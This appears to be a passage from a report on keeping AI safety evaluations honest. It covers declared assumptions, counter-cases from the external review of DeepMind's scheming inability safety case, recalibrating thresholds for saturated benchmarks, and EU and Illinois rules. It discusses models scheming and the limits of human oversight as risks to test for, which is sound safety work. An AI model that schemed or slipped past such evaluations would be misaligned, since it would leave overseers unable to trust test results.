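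A developer can't use another AI model as the control if M might be the first model with the capability. The developer then has to use people or specially trained copies of M, and should make a weaker claim.

### Declared assumptions and counter-cases

A developer that can no longer change its tests can still reinterpret them. If M passes the exercises, the developer may say that the exercises were never a good guide to real attacks. Barnett and Thiergart would make this harder by requiring developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. M's developer would have to declare in advance that the exercises represent real attacks, and could not easily deny it later.

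A developer who wants today's results to cover future models needs more assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart list seven. One is that simpler warning skills appear before the dangerous capability. Another is that the dangerous capability takes enough extra training computation for the developer to notice the warning skills and stop first. They think nobody can currently justify this second assumption, because the warning skills and the dangerous capability might appear together. They are more hopeful about tracking the changes in data, computation and training methods that make models more capable.

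Writing the list takes little effort, but halting development is very expensive, so a developer has a strong incentive to call a poor justification adequate. The remedy therefore depends on the reviewers. I know of no study that tests whether declaring assumptions changes a developer's decisions.

Benchmark designers often don't state such limits even for their own tests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 34% documented their blind spots.

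The developer also chooses which doubts to discuss. A counter-case takes away that choice, because its authors try to build the strongest argument that the system is not safe. The team behind *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* wrote three:

- The tests could not justify the claims about Gemini's abilities.
- The case relied too heavily on human oversight. It compared AI models with employees, but models work faster and on a larger scale, and many copies can fail in the same way.
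- Tests of a finished product are not enough without evidence about the organisation and the process that produced it.

The reviewers also found places where a developer could later change what its claim meant. DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They recommended that the case state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. M's developer could follow that recommendation with almost no effort.

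A full review takes more work. This one took about four person-months for a single round, which is too slow for a company that releases a model days after finishing it. Reviewers could prepare most of a counter-case earlier, since the argument and the planned tests are ready before the results. The evidence for the method is one review, and the people who carried it out also assessed it. A better trial would give reviewers several safety cases, some with deliberate flaws, and count how many flaws they found and how many sound cases they rejected.

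### Replacing a saturated test

M's question sets are nearly saturated, and the developer needs a way to replace them without resetting its safety threshold. It can run the old and new tests on the same models, with the same software, and work out which scores correspond.

Suppose the old set has a difficulty of 140 on the capability scale described earlier, the new one has a difficulty of 155, and both have a slope of 0.2. The developer had promised stronger safeguards at 80% on the old set, which corresponds to a capability of

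$$140 + \frac{\ln(0.8/0.2)}{0.2} \approx 146.9$$

A model at that level should score about 17% on the new set, so 17% is the equivalent threshold. If the developer kept the threshold at 80%, the required capability would rise by 15 points, though nothing would appear to have changed. M scored 84% on the old set and should score about 21% on the new one. M would still need the safeguards under the 17% threshold, but it would seem far from dangerous if the threshold stayed at 80%.

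The developer should choose linking models on both sides of the old threshold, publish the results and fix the new threshold before running M on the new set. It should then keep using both tests for a few releases. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact versions of models, prompts and automatic graders, since small changes can alter the scores.

If models that score 80% on the old test score anywhere from 5% to 50% on the new one, the tests probably measure different things. No threshold on the new test is then equivalent to the old threshold. The developer has to justify a new threshold separately, and the verdict from the old test stands until there is evidence against it.

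### Objections to fixing the rules

A test's registration only has to last for one release decision, which answers developers who object that AI tests age in months and a registered test may be useless by the time a model is ready. The developer can write a new plan for the next model, as long as it links the new tests to the old ones and keeps the earlier verdicts.

Fixed tests may also leak into training data, but leaks raise scores, so they rarely make a dangerous model look safe. A developer that suspects a leak can test the model on secret or newly written questions before dismissing a high score.

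The more serious objection is that registration can tie a developer to a bad measure. A developer that had registered SWE-bench Verified would have been committed to a test with many wrongly graded problems. But developers can still revise their plans after registering them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* registered its analysis and reported every departure from it. M's developer could similarly publish verdicts under both the original and revised rules and explain the change. A sensible safeguard would be to let changes that add protection take effect immediately but require outside review before changes that remove it.

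A developer could still register a lenient rule, such as one that counts M as safe unless it passes all ten tests. But registration lets a reviewer calculate, before the results arrive, how many dangerous models the rule would clear, and ask for a better one.

### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models must write a framework that describes and justifies their criteria for acceptable risk, including risk tiers. The framework must also describe the safeguards for each tier and the points in development that trigger extra testing. Developers must confirm the framework at least two weeks before release and give every update a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

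These rules make it harder to change a threshold without anyone noticing. They are weaker than preregistration because a developer may already have seen its test results two weeks before release, and because a risk tier does not have to include a score on any test.

The Code also requires developers to submit a report before release that includes their risk analysis and external evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a secondary source on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two exemptions from external evaluation. One applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The other applies when a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which depends partly on the two models having similar benchmark scores. The second exemption could let a model skip external evaluation even if it has an unusual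 skill that the shared benchmarks don't measure.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US state law requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Comparable laws in California and New York have no such requirement (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Large developers in Illinois must publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk and third-party evaluations, and report on new models before deploying them. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing audit results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

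The auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with its framework, so the audit's value depends heavily on how specific the framework is. If M's developer had written that it would apply stronger safeguards when M solved 20 of 40 named exercises, an auditor could check the score and whether the safeguards were applied. If the developer had promised only to consider relevant tests, it could pass the audit whatever M scored.
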